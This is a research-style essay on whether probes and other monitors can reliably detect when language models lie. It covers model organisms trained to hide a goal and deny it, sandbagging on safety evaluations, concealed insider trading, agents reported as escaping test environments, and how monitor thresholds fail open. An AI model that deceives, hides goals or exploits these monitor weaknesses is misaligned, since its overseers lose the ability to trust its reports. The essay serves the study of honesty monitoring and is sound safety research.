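# How Much Mechanistic Understanding Is Needed to Trust Monitors of AI Honesty

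## Honesty monitors, distribution shift and four levels of understanding

An honesty monitor is a procedure that scores a language model's statements for whether the model takes them to be false. A black-box monitor uses only the text, and is often a second language model instructed to look for deception. A white-box monitor uses the numbers that the monitored model computes internally while it processes the text. AI developers and outside auditors study both kinds because they want to ask a model questions that only it could answer, such as whether it has an undisclosed goal, and need a way to check its answers.

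Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built a case in which the text doesn't reveal whether a model is lying. They trained a language model to steer certain customers' questions about GPUs, the chips that run AI workloads, toward a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs, and to deny having any such goal. When an interrogator asks about the goal, the model lies and denies it. A second model, which started from the same base model but never acquired the goal, truthfully gives the same denial. Once the researchers remove the reasoning that each model wrote before answering, the two transcripts have the same structure, and a reader who doesn't know how the models were made can't tell which denial is the lie. Any difference between the two denials would have to be in the models' internals.

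A model organism, named by analogy with the laboratory mouse, is a model that researchers train to have a known hidden behaviour. The first denial is a lie because the model making it takes it to be false, though it is harder to say what it means for a machine to take something to be false. Whether a statement is a lie therefore depends on the model making it. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's Deception Team, 2026) accordingly defines a lie detector as something that takes a statement and classifies whether it is a lie for the model in question.

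### From text to activations

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A look-up table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and a stack of layers then revises that vector step by step. Every layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward part processes each position by itself. The layer adds the output of both to the vector it received. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), with the token's position left out:

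h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is the token's vector after layer l, a(l) is the attention output and f(l) is the feed-forward output. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that information from early layers tends to persist into later ones because layers add to the stream rather than replace it. A later layer can still cancel what an earlier one added. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by a matrix to get one number for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts those numbers into probabilities. The model samples the next token from that distribution, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes. It then adds the token to the end of the text and repeats the process.

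Activations are the numbers that the network computes at each layer. The Bird Labs model has 64 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers, so the residual stream alone contains about 328,000 numbers per token, or about 16 million for a fifty-token denial. These numbers are unlabeled, and none of them appear in the transcript. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that the network learns.

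### What a monitor takes in and puts out

The most common white-box monitor is a probe, a small classifier that its builder trains to predict a label, such as lie or honest, from activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write out the simplest version. In slightly simplified notation:

score = σ( (1/n) · Σ w·x(j) + b )

The vector x(j) holds the activations of token j at one chosen layer, and the sum runs over all n tokens. The vector w holds one weight for each number in x(j), and training on labelled examples sets w and the constant b. The function σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Kramár and colleagues' probes detect users who want Gemini's help with cyberattacks, but a probe of this type for detecting Gemini's lies differs only in its training labels. Computing the sum takes little extra computation because the model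 has already produced the activations.

Someone building a detector has to choose which layers and tokens it uses, and what text to run the model on. Hollinsworth and colleagues take activations from six layers, spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth, over the tokens of the last exchange. They often append a question ("Did you respond truthfully?") instead of scoring the suspect answer directly. They write the model's reply for it, once as "Yes." and once as "No.", and take the difference between the two scores. This removes the part of the score that comes from the context rather than the answer. A detector that works on replies the model did not produce is called off-policy, while one that works on the model's own output is called on-policy. In March 2026, FAR.AI's Deception Team considered it an open question whether off-policy lie detection is practical.

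The output is a single number. Someone must choose the score at which it counts as a detection, and decide whether a detection should stop the reply, call a human, or pass the case to a slower monitor. Kramár and colleagues describe using two thresholds, so that the probe decides the cases with very high or very low scores and a full language model judges those in between.

The right threshold depends on how many false alarms the operator can tolerate. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets its threshold so that 1% of replies in ordinary chat, unrelated to deception, would exceed it. Choosing the threshold this way requires no examples of lies, but it assumes that honest statements in later use will score much as ordinary chat does.

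### Counting the errors

At a given threshold, a monitor's true-positive rate is the share of lies it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of honest statements it flags.

Suppose a monitor scores nine statements on an unbounded scale. Four are lies, with scores of 9, 8, 5 and 3. Five are honest, with scores of 6, 4, 2, 1 and 0. If the monitor flags scores of 6 or higher, it catches two of the four lies, a true-positive rate of 50%, and wrongly flags one of the five honest statements, a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 7 would remove the false alarm without losing any detections. Lowering it from 6 to 3 would catch every lie but add a second false alarm.

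AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a monitor's performance across all possible thresholds in one number. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. More simply, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest statement. Medicine uses the same measure for diagnostic tests, with sick and healthy patients, and *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* gives the same interpretation. The nine statements make twenty pairs of one lie and one honest statement. The lie scores higher in seventeen of them, so the AUROC is 17/20, or 0.85. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what coin-flipping would achieve. Below 0.5, honest statements tend to score higher than lies.

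AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it contains no information about how well any particular threshold works. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) stress that shifting every score by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged but can still make the alarm unreliable. The nine statements show this effect if the threshold stays at 6.

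| | Lies | Honest statements | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 9, 8, 5, 3 | 6, 4, 2, 1, 0 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 0.85 |
| Every score 3 higher | 12, 11, 8, 6 | 9, 7, 5, 4, 3 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0.85 |
| Every score 3 lower | 6, 5, 2, 0 | 3, 1, −1, −2, −3 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 0.85 |

Shire and Kim say that a monitor fails closed when its false-positive rate at least doubles, as in the second row, and fails open when that rate drops to half or less, as in the third. Failing open is harder to notice because the operator sees only that the monitor raises few alarms.

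Operators aim for false-positive rates as low as 1% because honest statements usually far outnumber lies. If a million statements include 100 lies, a monitor that catches 95% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate would raise 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false.

### Four ways the cases can change

Each of these figures describes a monitor's performance on a particular set of cases. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to build and test a monitor and the cases it is later used on. Some shift is almost unavoidable for honesty monitors. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that nobody has examples of the lies that may matter most, those of a highly capable model with bad aims, so every evaluation has to estimate performance on cases it does not contain.

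The usual way to make that estimate is to train a monitor on one kind of lie, freeze it, and score it on another. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) follows this design, training probes on lies that a model told under instruction and scoring them, without retraining, on lies whose label depends on what the model answers when asked neutrally. The transcript alone therefore does not reveal the label. Even the scaling of the inputs can spoil such a test. A deployed auditor can standardise activations only with averages from the training cases. A researcher who has the whole new set could use its averages instead, but no auditor would have that information at the time. The study therefore reports the two versions separately.

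Four kinds of shift matter for what follows. The first is a change of topic, as when a probe trained on lies about geography is applied to lies about software. Researchers test for it by training probes on one dataset and applying them to another. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) does this between collections of trivia questions and between two sets of mathematics problems, though its probes predict properties other than lying. This first kind also includes changes in the form of the text. Kramár and colleagues had to deal with prompts much longer than their training examples and with multi-turn conversations.

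The motive for lying can also change. A model may say something false because its instructions tell it to, because it is playing a role, or because a user is pressing for a certain answer. It may also engage in strategic deception, misleading someone because the false belief serves a goal. A probe trained only on lies told on instruction can't learn from that data what those lies have in common with other kinds. To cover more of this range, Cooney and colleagues wrote 64 prompts that induce lying for various reasons and paired them with 64 that encourage honesty. They applied both to trivia questions that the model answers correctly when nothing prompts it to lie or to be honest.

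In most training sets for probes, the model lies because the text it is processing asks it to. In a model organism, the disposition to lie is in the weights, the network's learned parameters, and the text contains no trace of it. Cooney and colleagues made their organisms by writing a prompt that described a hidden behaviour and how to deny it, collecting the model's responses under that prompt, having another model tidy them, and then training the model on those responses with the prompt removed. The trained model denies the behaviour without being told to, so a monitor that had been responding to the instruction would have nothing to detect.

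Finally, the model itself can change while the questions stay the same. Companies update their models often, and Shire and Kim describe an operator who sets a monitor's threshold once and freezes it, after which the model is updated on a schedule the operator did not choose. The probe's weights w were fit to the old model's activations, and the new model's activations may not carry the same information in the same direction. Several shifts can also happen at once. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* considers a monitor developed on an accessible model with public data and then applied to a different model running on private data.

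### Four levels of understanding

One response to all this is to test monitors on more kinds of cases. Another is to find out what the monitored signal is and what it does in the model, hoping that this knowledge will carry over to untested cases. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside neural networks, aims to do the second. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. They distinguish reverse engineering, in which researchers take a network apart and work out what each part does, from concept-based work, in which they start from a human concept and look for parts that correspond to it. Lie probes are concept-based, and Sharkey and colleagues list an open problem with this approach, which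 is that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables.

Between a bare correlation and a full reverse engineering there is a good deal of room. The following four levels are a working order for that room and not a standard scale in the field:

1. Decodability: an observer can read the signal, meaning that some classifier predicts from the activations whether the model is lying.
2. Causal use: changing the signal inside the model changes what the model goes on to say.
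3. Component status: changing the signal changes the lying, changing whether the model lies changes the signal, and the signal takes similar values in both kinds of experiment.
4. Circuit account: researchers know how the model computes the signal, what the signal feeds into, and by which alternative routes the model could produce a lie without it.

Each level takes more work than the one before, and building a working probe requires only the first. The question is which level is enough for each kind of trust.

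Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among several, and it is useful even if it picks up something that merely accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour. Under the strong hope, it supports claims that a safety argument would rest on, such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability". An auditor who wants a hint about where to look next and a company deciding whether to release a model could use the same probe, but they would need quite different reasons for trusting its results.

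### Why the question is pressing in 2026

Hollinsworth and colleagues point to a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents, models that act through software tools with little supervision, escaped their test environments, broke into companies' systems and tried to mislead people. A model can also say things it believes are false without having a hidden goal. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more likely to follow operators' instructions to assert claims it knows are false.

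Many monitors rely on chain-of-thought, the reasoning that models write out before they answer. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) notes that this reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues add that developers have accidentally put training pressure on it several times, and that models are becoming more capable without it. White-box monitors are the obvious alternative, and Google already monitors Gemini's users with misuse probes informed by Kramár and colleagues' findings. In March 2026, FAR.AI's Deception Team considered it under-explored whether anyone can be confident in such a method beyond the cases used to train it, and expected that answering this would require much larger and more varied datasets.

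## What an activation probe measures

According to a representational account of lying, some pattern in a model's activations carries information about whether the model is lying, and a monitor works by reading this pattern. The account does not specify how the model computes the pattern or which parts of the model respond to it. Researchers usually support the account by building a probe and showing that it can distinguish lies from honest statements outside its training data. The strength of this evidence depends on the probe's training examples and on what it takes for an internal state to represent something.

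### Building a probe

The probe's builder starts with pairs of responses that differ in honesty and in as little else as possible. A common method is to run the model on the same statement under two instructions, one to be honest and one to deceive. The builder then averages the activations at a chosen layer over all tokens of the response. This gives one vector x per response, with a label y that is 1 for deceptive and 0 for honest.

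The next step is to find a direction that separates the two groups. Logistic regression uses the earlier formula for a probe's score, where σ(z) is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and treats the score p as the probability that a response is deceptive. It chooses the weights w and the constant b that make the following quantity as small as possible over the n training responses:

−(1/n) · Σ [ y·ln p + (1 − y)·ln(1 − p) ] + λ‖w‖²

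The first part, the cross-entropy loss, is close to zero when the probe gives the correct labels high probability, and it grows without limit as the probability of any correct label approaches zero. The second part penalises large weights. With 5,120 numbers per vector and a few hundred training responses, some direction would almost certainly separate the two groups perfectly even if the builder had assigned the labels at random. Success on the training set therefore means very little, and builders rely on the penalty and on held-out responses to rule out directions that separate the groups by chance.

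A simpler method involves no fitting. The builder sets w to the difference between the mean of the deceptive vectors and the mean of the honest ones.

What a probe measures depends mostly on the contrast its builder wrote into the training pairs. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google, while varying four things. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer for 2.7%, the set of facts for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%.

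### An example in two dimensions

Suppose that a model had only two activations per token, and that six training responses had the averages below.

| Response | Average activations x | Score w·x |
|---|---|---|
| Honest A | (1, 1) | 5 |
| Honest B | (2, 3) | 12 |
| Honest C | (3, 2) | 13 |
| Deceptive D | (4, 3) | 18 |
| Deceptive E | (5, 5) | 25 |
| Deceptive F | (6, 4) | 26 |

The honest mean is (2, 2) and the deceptive mean is (5, 4), so w is (3, 2). The score of response D is 3·4 + 2·3 = 18. If D consists of three tokens with activations (2, 1), (5, 4) and (5, 4), their scores are 8, 23 and 23, which also average 18. A linear probe gives the same result whether the builder averages the activations or the scores.

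The midpoint of the two means scores 16.5, and a threshold there classifies all six responses correctly. An operator who cares about false alarms would instead set the threshold using scores from ordinary chat. If the two highest scores among a hundred chat replies were 22 and 19, a threshold of 20 would flag one of those replies, but it would also miss response D.

The first activation alone, with a threshold of 3.5, separates the six responses as well as the direction (3, 2) does. But the two probes give different results for a new response at (3, 5). The probe that uses (3, 2) gives it a score of 19 and classifies it as deceptive, while the probe that uses only the first activation gives it a score of 3 and classifies it as honest. The training data cannot be used to determine which classification is right.

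### Representations as the unit of explanation

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) built a research programme around directions of this kind. It borrows a distinction from neuroscience between the Sherringtonian view, that cognition results from connections between individual neurons, and the Hopfieldian view, that it results from patterns of activity across populations of neurons. The paper places mechanistic interpretability, understood as the search for circuits of connected neurons or features, on the Sherringtonian side and its own work on the Hopfieldian side.

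They argue for working from the top down partly by analogy. One could in principle derive human psychology from neurotransmitters, or understand a program from its assembly code, but this is often not useful and can hide patterns that exist only at the higher level. They add that finding circuits takes a great deal of manual work, and that researchers have removed entire layers from a network with surprisingly little damage, which they consider incompatible with a purely circuit-based account.

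The last point seems too strong, since a network with several circuits for the same job would also keep working after losing one. The analogies support looking for high-level units, but they don't show that any particular direction is such a unit. Biologists can talk about cells without talking about molecules because cells support reliable predictions in situations nobody has examined yet. A direction found in a set of contrasting prompts has to support such predictions too before we can treat it as a high-level unit.

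Their basic method, linear artificial tomography, is similar to the recipe above but mostly doesn't use labels. The researchers run the model on 5 to 128 stimuli, pair up the resulting vectors and subtract one from the other in each pair. They then use principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences vary most, which they call the reading vector. A response's score is its dot product with that vector. They acknowledge that with so few stimuli, a small fraction of runs pick up some superficial feature of the sample and do much worse.

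To study honesty, Zou and colleagues told a model to be honest or dishonest while it processed true statements. The reading vector distinguished the two conditions in held-out examples with over 90% accuracy. They then made a lie detector by summing the scores over the middle 20 layers, and tested it on scenarios that gave the model an incentive to lie instead of an instruction. In one, the model plays a student who has thrown away the teacher's gradebook and must report a grade. It first admits to a D−, then claims a B+ after the user adds pressure, and the detector responds more strongly when it makes the second claim. But the detector also responded when the model was only discussing what would happen if it lied. Zou and colleagues suggest that it detects thinking about lying as well as lying. A detector that responded merely to the topic of lying would behave the same way, and they left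 a full evaluation to later work.

Zou and colleagues also distinguish truthfulness from honesty. A truthful model avoids asserting falsehoods, while an honest one asserts what it believes, which may be wrong. They use this distinction to interpret their result on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Under standard scoring, the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2-Chat chose the right answer 29.9% of the time. Choosing the answer with the highest score on a truthfulness direction raised this to as much as 69.8%. They conclude that the model often knowingly gives answers that depart from its own concept of truth. This follows only if the direction captures what the model believes, because a direction that predicts which answers are true, but that the model does not use, would give the same results.

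### A probe for strategic deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues took simple facts and contrasting instructions from this line of work and tested whether the resulting probe could catch strategic deception. According to *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, one instruction reads "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "an honest" with "a deceptive". The same response follows either instruction, and the researchers supply it themselves, such as a sentence about the blue whale being the largest mammal. They leave the end of each sentence out of the training data, so the probe is trained on "The blue whale is the" but not on the word that would make the statement true or false.

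The cut prevents the probe from learning to recognise false sentences, but it also leaves the training set without any completed lies. The labels record which of two instructions the model had received. It was an open question whether a direction learned from them would respond to deception that was requested less explicitly or not at all.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on the model's own responses in scenarios that included concealing insider trading, deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations (sandbagging), and role-play. They reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. They also reported that the probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies.

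The second result has not been fully reproduced. When Cooney and colleagues re-implemented the method in 2026, they could match the published performance only by copying what looked like a mistake in the released code. The method as described sets the threshold using the average score of each reply, but the code set it at the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled across all replies.

These procedures can give different thresholds when replies vary in length. Suppose there are 98 chat replies of 100 tokens each, with token scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and two replies of 10 tokens each, in which every token scores 3. The short replies contribute 20 of the 9,820 tokens, so the 99th percentile of the pool is about 0.99. Both short replies exceed it, and the false-positive rate is 2%, twice what the operator intended.

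Correcting the calibration lowered the share of deceptive responses caught in the role-play test from 96% to 73.2%. The probe's scores did not change, so the corrected threshold must be higher, and the old one must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies. The AUROC is also unchanged, so the probe ranks responses as well as its builders said, but an operator who needs few false alarms will miss about a quarter of the lies in that test. The original paper had already warned, as Cooney and colleagues note, that small changes such as using a different layer can greatly affect how many lies the probe catches.

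Later work found that such probes do much worse on some kinds of deception. One is role-played beliefs, on which *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes. Even the good results don't establish what the probe measures.

### From a correlate to a representation

A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Yet much work with probes rests on an assumption that *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) spells out in its strong form: a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict that property from its activations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probing to a long philosophical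 tradition of explaining representation in terms of carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire.

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding gives three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. She draws them from widely accepted ideas in the philosophy of cognitive science and treats them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

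The first condition, information, is that the activations carry information about the property. Harding measures this by mutual information, the amount by which seeing the activations h reduces uncertainty about the label Z:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label Z before seeing the activations h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. No probe's expected cross-entropy loss can be lower than H(Z | h), so the activations carry at least H(Z) minus that loss in information about the label. For example, if half the responses are lies, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about whether a response is a lie.

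The second condition, use, requires the model to draw on this information in performing its task, which matches the level of causal use described earlier. A probe can be accurate without meeting this condition. For example, Zou and colleagues compared ways of locating a direction for utility (how desirable a situation is). The direction from logistic regression predicted utility most accurately, but strengthening or suppressing it changed the model's behaviour little or not at all. The difference of class means did best overall when they considered accuracy and effects on behaviour together.

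The third condition is that misrepresentation must be possible. Harding imagines BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifying "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. The model might do this because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, correcting only that information inside the model should improve its classification of the sentence. An activation that merely correlates with a property, as smoke does with fire, can be absent when the property is present, but it can't misrepresent the property in this sense, because the rest of the model doesn't use it as information about the property.

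This condition distinguishes two ways an honesty monitor can miss a lie. The probe may misread a signal that the rest of the model uses correctly, which a better probe would fix. Or the signal itself may be wrong, so that the model's later layers process the lie as an honest statement, and a better probe would not help.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes this third condition. It argues that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success at a task, and that we therefore can't determine whether a state represents something by checking whether it can misrepresent it.

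### Criteria for belief

A monitor could also find out what a model believes and compare that with what it says. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires that what a probe decodes from a model's activations be mostly true on subjects where the model should know the answers. Researchers can therefore use only settled, uncontroversial facts, where truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. A probe trained only for accuracy may have learned to detect any of these instead of truth.

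In an earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector*, Levinstein and Herrmann re-examined probes by Azaria and Mitchell that had learned to classify statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" as true or false. The original datasets contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. Guessing would be right about half the time. The probes still failed to generalise after some training on other negated sentences, so they had not found the model's representation of truth, if it has one.

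Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to fit together. A model that strongly believes a sentence should disbelieve its negation, and rewording the sentence should make no difference. A researcher can test this without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it is either even or odd. However, beliefs can be coherent without being true, and what most Westerners believe may be roughly as consistent as the truth. *Still No Lie Detector* found that a method by Burns and colleagues, which searches for a direction using consistency alone, was also fragile.

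Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. If a model represents truth along one direction for sentences about cities and along a nearly perpendicular one for sentences about plants, a probe trained on cities will be close to useless for plants. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction differed even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein describe the criterion as pragmatic. A model might represent truth in a piecemeal way that researchers can't yet decode, and better methods might later recover a uniform pattern.

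Their fourth criterion is use, as in Harding's account, but they think use is harder to test for belief than for grammar. If researchers change a model's internal representation of a noun from plural to singular, they know in advance how the verb that follows should change. A belief has no such fixed effect on what a model says. A model trying to tell the truth and one trying to deceive would both do better with accurate beliefs, but they would say opposite things.

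### What a high AUROC establishes

The criteria for belief carry over fairly easily to a signal of lying. The table sets them beside Harding's conditions.

| Condition | Source | What it requires of a lie signal | What a high AUROC on held-out cases shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information, or accuracy | Harding; Herrmann and Levinstein | The signal differs between lies and honest statements | That it does so for cases like those in the test |
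| Use | Harding; Herrmann and Levinstein | The model draws on the signal in producing its output | Nothing |
| Misrepresentation | Harding | The signal can be wrong in a way that affects the output | Nothing |
| Coherence | Herrmann and Levinstein | Rewording a lie leaves the score alone, and negating it reverses the score | Nothing, unless the test includes such variants |
| Uniformity | Herrmann and Levinstein | The same direction works across subjects | As much as the range of subjects in the test allows |

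A high AUROC thus shows that a probe's scores carry information about honesty, and little else. Scores with an AUROC of 0.05 carry as much information as scores with an AUROC of 0.95, because reversing the sign of every score turns one AUROC into the other. An auditor who doesn't know that the sign has flipped would mistake lying for honesty and honesty for lying.

How much information activations carry about deception also depends on the set of cases. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* trained a separate probe on 80% of each of ten deception datasets and tested it on the remainder. On nine of the ten, the AUROC was at least 0.993. Within each of those nine datasets, the activations therefore carry nearly all the information a monitor would need. The same study found no single probe that worked best on every dataset, so the ten results don't show that the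 datasets share one signal of deception. Each probe may be detecting something specific to its own dataset.

Harding accepts this relativity and defines representation relative to a given task. *Representation in large language models* objects that this makes claims about representation much less general and therefore less explanatory. The loss of generality may be acceptable to someone who wants to understand how a model handles one benchmark. It is more serious for an auditor, who must judge statements that no benchmark contains.

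Even if a lie probe's signal met every condition in the table, it would still be only one number for a whole response. If the response made three claims, an auditor couldn't tell from that number which of them the model takes to be false, or what it believes instead. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that probes usually decode concepts, such as *cat*, and not whole propositions, such as *the cat sat on the mat*. Researchers can train a probe for a particular proposition, but standard methods require a new probe for each one.

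Of the five conditions, uniformity is the most relevant to whether a monitor will work on unfamiliar lies. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a strongly uniform signal would let researchers read a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't know the truth. But probing can provide evidence of uniformity only by covering more subjects where the correct labels are known, and researchers don't have those labels for the lies that may matter most.

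## Tests for whether a part belongs to a mechanism

The earlier definition of component status comes from a debate in the philosophy of science about how to test whether a part belongs to a mechanism. Philosophers have had this debate since 2007, mostly using examples from neuroscience.

### Mechanisms and their parts

*Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) defines a mechanism as a collection of entities whose organized activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon, which is what the mechanism does. The paper's main example is how the roundworm *C. elegans* backs up when something touches its head. Two sensory neurons, ALML and ALMR, turn the touch into an electrical signal, which travels through other neurons to the motor neurons and muscles that move the worm backward.

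A mechanism is always for a particular behaviour, so researchers have to name the behaviour before they can ask which parts belong to the mechanism. In a worm, a muscle that matters for backing up may be irrelevant to feeding.

An etiological explanation of a behaviour describes its earlier causes, while a constitutive explanation describes the working parts involved in it. The entry on mechanistic explanation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the difference with memory. An account of how children develop the ability to recall past episodes is etiological, and an account of how people encode such memories is constitutive. Constitutive relevance is the relation between a mechanism and the parts that a constitutive explanation should mention.

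Many parts of a thing do not belong to the mechanism behind a given behavior. Baumgartner and Casini, in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* (2017), use a cruising car as their example. The engine, the transmission and the turning wheels are components of its movement, while the ashtray clearly isn't. The air conditioning is a harder case because the engine drives it, so it starts and stops with the engine and correlates well with the car's movement, but it contributes nothing to that movement. Craver calls such a part a sterile effect.

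The same problem arises in neuroscience. Blood flow in the brain changes reliably when a person performs a cognitive task, so researchers who use brain scanners treat the change as a sign that a region is active. But they don't regard it as part of how the person performs the task.

### Mutual manipulability

Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) proposes a way to separate components from mere correlates. It draws on experiments neuroscientists already do. They suppress or stimulate a part and observe the whole, or they set the whole in motion and record from the part. With the worm, researchers would remove the ALML neuron, pass current into it, or record from it while tapping the worm's head.

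Craver's test is called mutual manipulability. Let ψ be the behaviour of the whole and φ the activity of something inside it. According to the test, φ is constitutively relevant to ψ if two conditions hold:

- CR1: when an ideal intervention sets φ to the value φ1, ψ takes the value f(φ1).
- CR2: when an ideal intervention sets ψ to the value ψ1, φ takes the value g(ψ1).

The functions f and g stand for whatever dependence the experimenters find. In plain words, changing the part changes the whole, and vice versa.

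The notion of an ideal intervention comes from the philosopher James Woodward. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016), set out Woodward's definition, under which an intervention I on X with respect to Y has to meet four requirements:

- I causes X.
- I acts as a switch for X's other causes, so that X's value depends on I alone.
- Every causal path from I to Y goes through X.
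- I is statistically independent of any cause of Y that acts by a path avoiding X.

A barometer shows why the requirements matter. People can predict a storm from a falling barometer, but that doesn't show whether the barometer causes the storm. Lowering the air pressure over a whole region would move the needle and might bring a storm, but this experiment breaks the rule about paths because the pressure would affect the weather without going through the barometer. Moving the needle by hand breaks none of the rules, and no storm follows.

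Craver also held that a part is irrelevant if changing it can't change the whole and changing the whole can't change it. Read literally, his conditions neither include nor exclude blood flow, because performing a task changes the blood flow but preventing the increase doesn't stop the person from performing the task. Craver and colleagues write that relevance is indeterminate when only one direction holds. In the 2007 book, Craver nevertheless excludes blood flow because people can do the task without the increase. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, cite that passage as evidence that Craver needed the test to exclude parts as well as include them.

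### Changing a whole without touching its parts

Under CR2, researchers intervene on the whole and look for a change in the part. Critics argued that no such intervention can be ideal. Baumgartner and Gebharter explain the argument with *Mimosa*, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Certain cells release potassium ions and lose pressure, and their tissue collapses. These events make up the folding.

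A touch changes both the folding and the potassium release. There are three ways this could happen:

- The touch causes the folding, which causes the release.
- The touch causes the release, which causes the folding.
- The touch causes each of them by its own path.

Most philosophers of mechanism deny that the folding causes the potassium release or that the release causes the folding, because a cause has to be distinct from its effect and the release is part of the folding. Craver and colleagues quote David Lewis's point that a person's speaking doesn't cause that person to speak loudly. The remaining possibility is that the touch causes both. But the touch would then affect the release through a causal path that bypasses the folding, which an ideal intervention doesn't allow.

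The argument applies beyond plants because it assumes only supervenience, the widely accepted view that a whole's behaviour can't change unless something in its parts changes. Anything that changes the whole must therefore also change at least one part, and by a separate path. Philosophers call such an intervention fat-handed. A researcher can sometimes change a part without changing the whole, though, because two different arrangements of the parts can produce the same overall behaviour. If mutual manipulability is necessary for being a component, and CR2 is impossible to satisfy, then nothing is a component of anything.

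Krickel's *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance* (2018) reviews several proposed solutions. Bert Leuridan treats constitutive relevance as a special kind of causal relevance, which means accepting that parts and wholes can cause each other. Woodward loosened the definition of an intervention so that a change in X may also affect Y through whatever X non-causally depends on. Under his definition, the touch counts as an intervention on the folding.

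The looser definition makes the experiment possible but much less informative. If one cause changes two things at once, the fact that they change together is no evidence of a further relation between them. Baumgartner and Casini showed in 2017 that a model in which the potassium release helps constitute the folding fits the results no better than one in which the touch merely causes both. Krickel instead treats constitution as non-causal and looks for causal relations between the components and temporal parts of the phenomenon. For example, activity in a mouse's hippocampus could affect a later part of its swim through a water maze.

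Gualtiero Piccinini argued in a blog post, *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, that scientists do top-down experiments all the time, so an argument that they are impossible must have misdescribed them. Piccinini suggested that experimenters intervene on the input to the whole, and that the input then affects the parts.

### Matched interlevel experiments

In their 2021 reply, Craver and colleagues make this idea precise by describing a phenomenon as a process that begins with an input, ψin, and ends with an output, ψout. For the worm, the input is a tap on the head and the output is backward movement. A researcher who taps the worm intervenes on the input, not on the reflex as a whole. The neuron fires after the tap and before the movement, so every experiment tests an ordinary causal claim about events that don't overlap.

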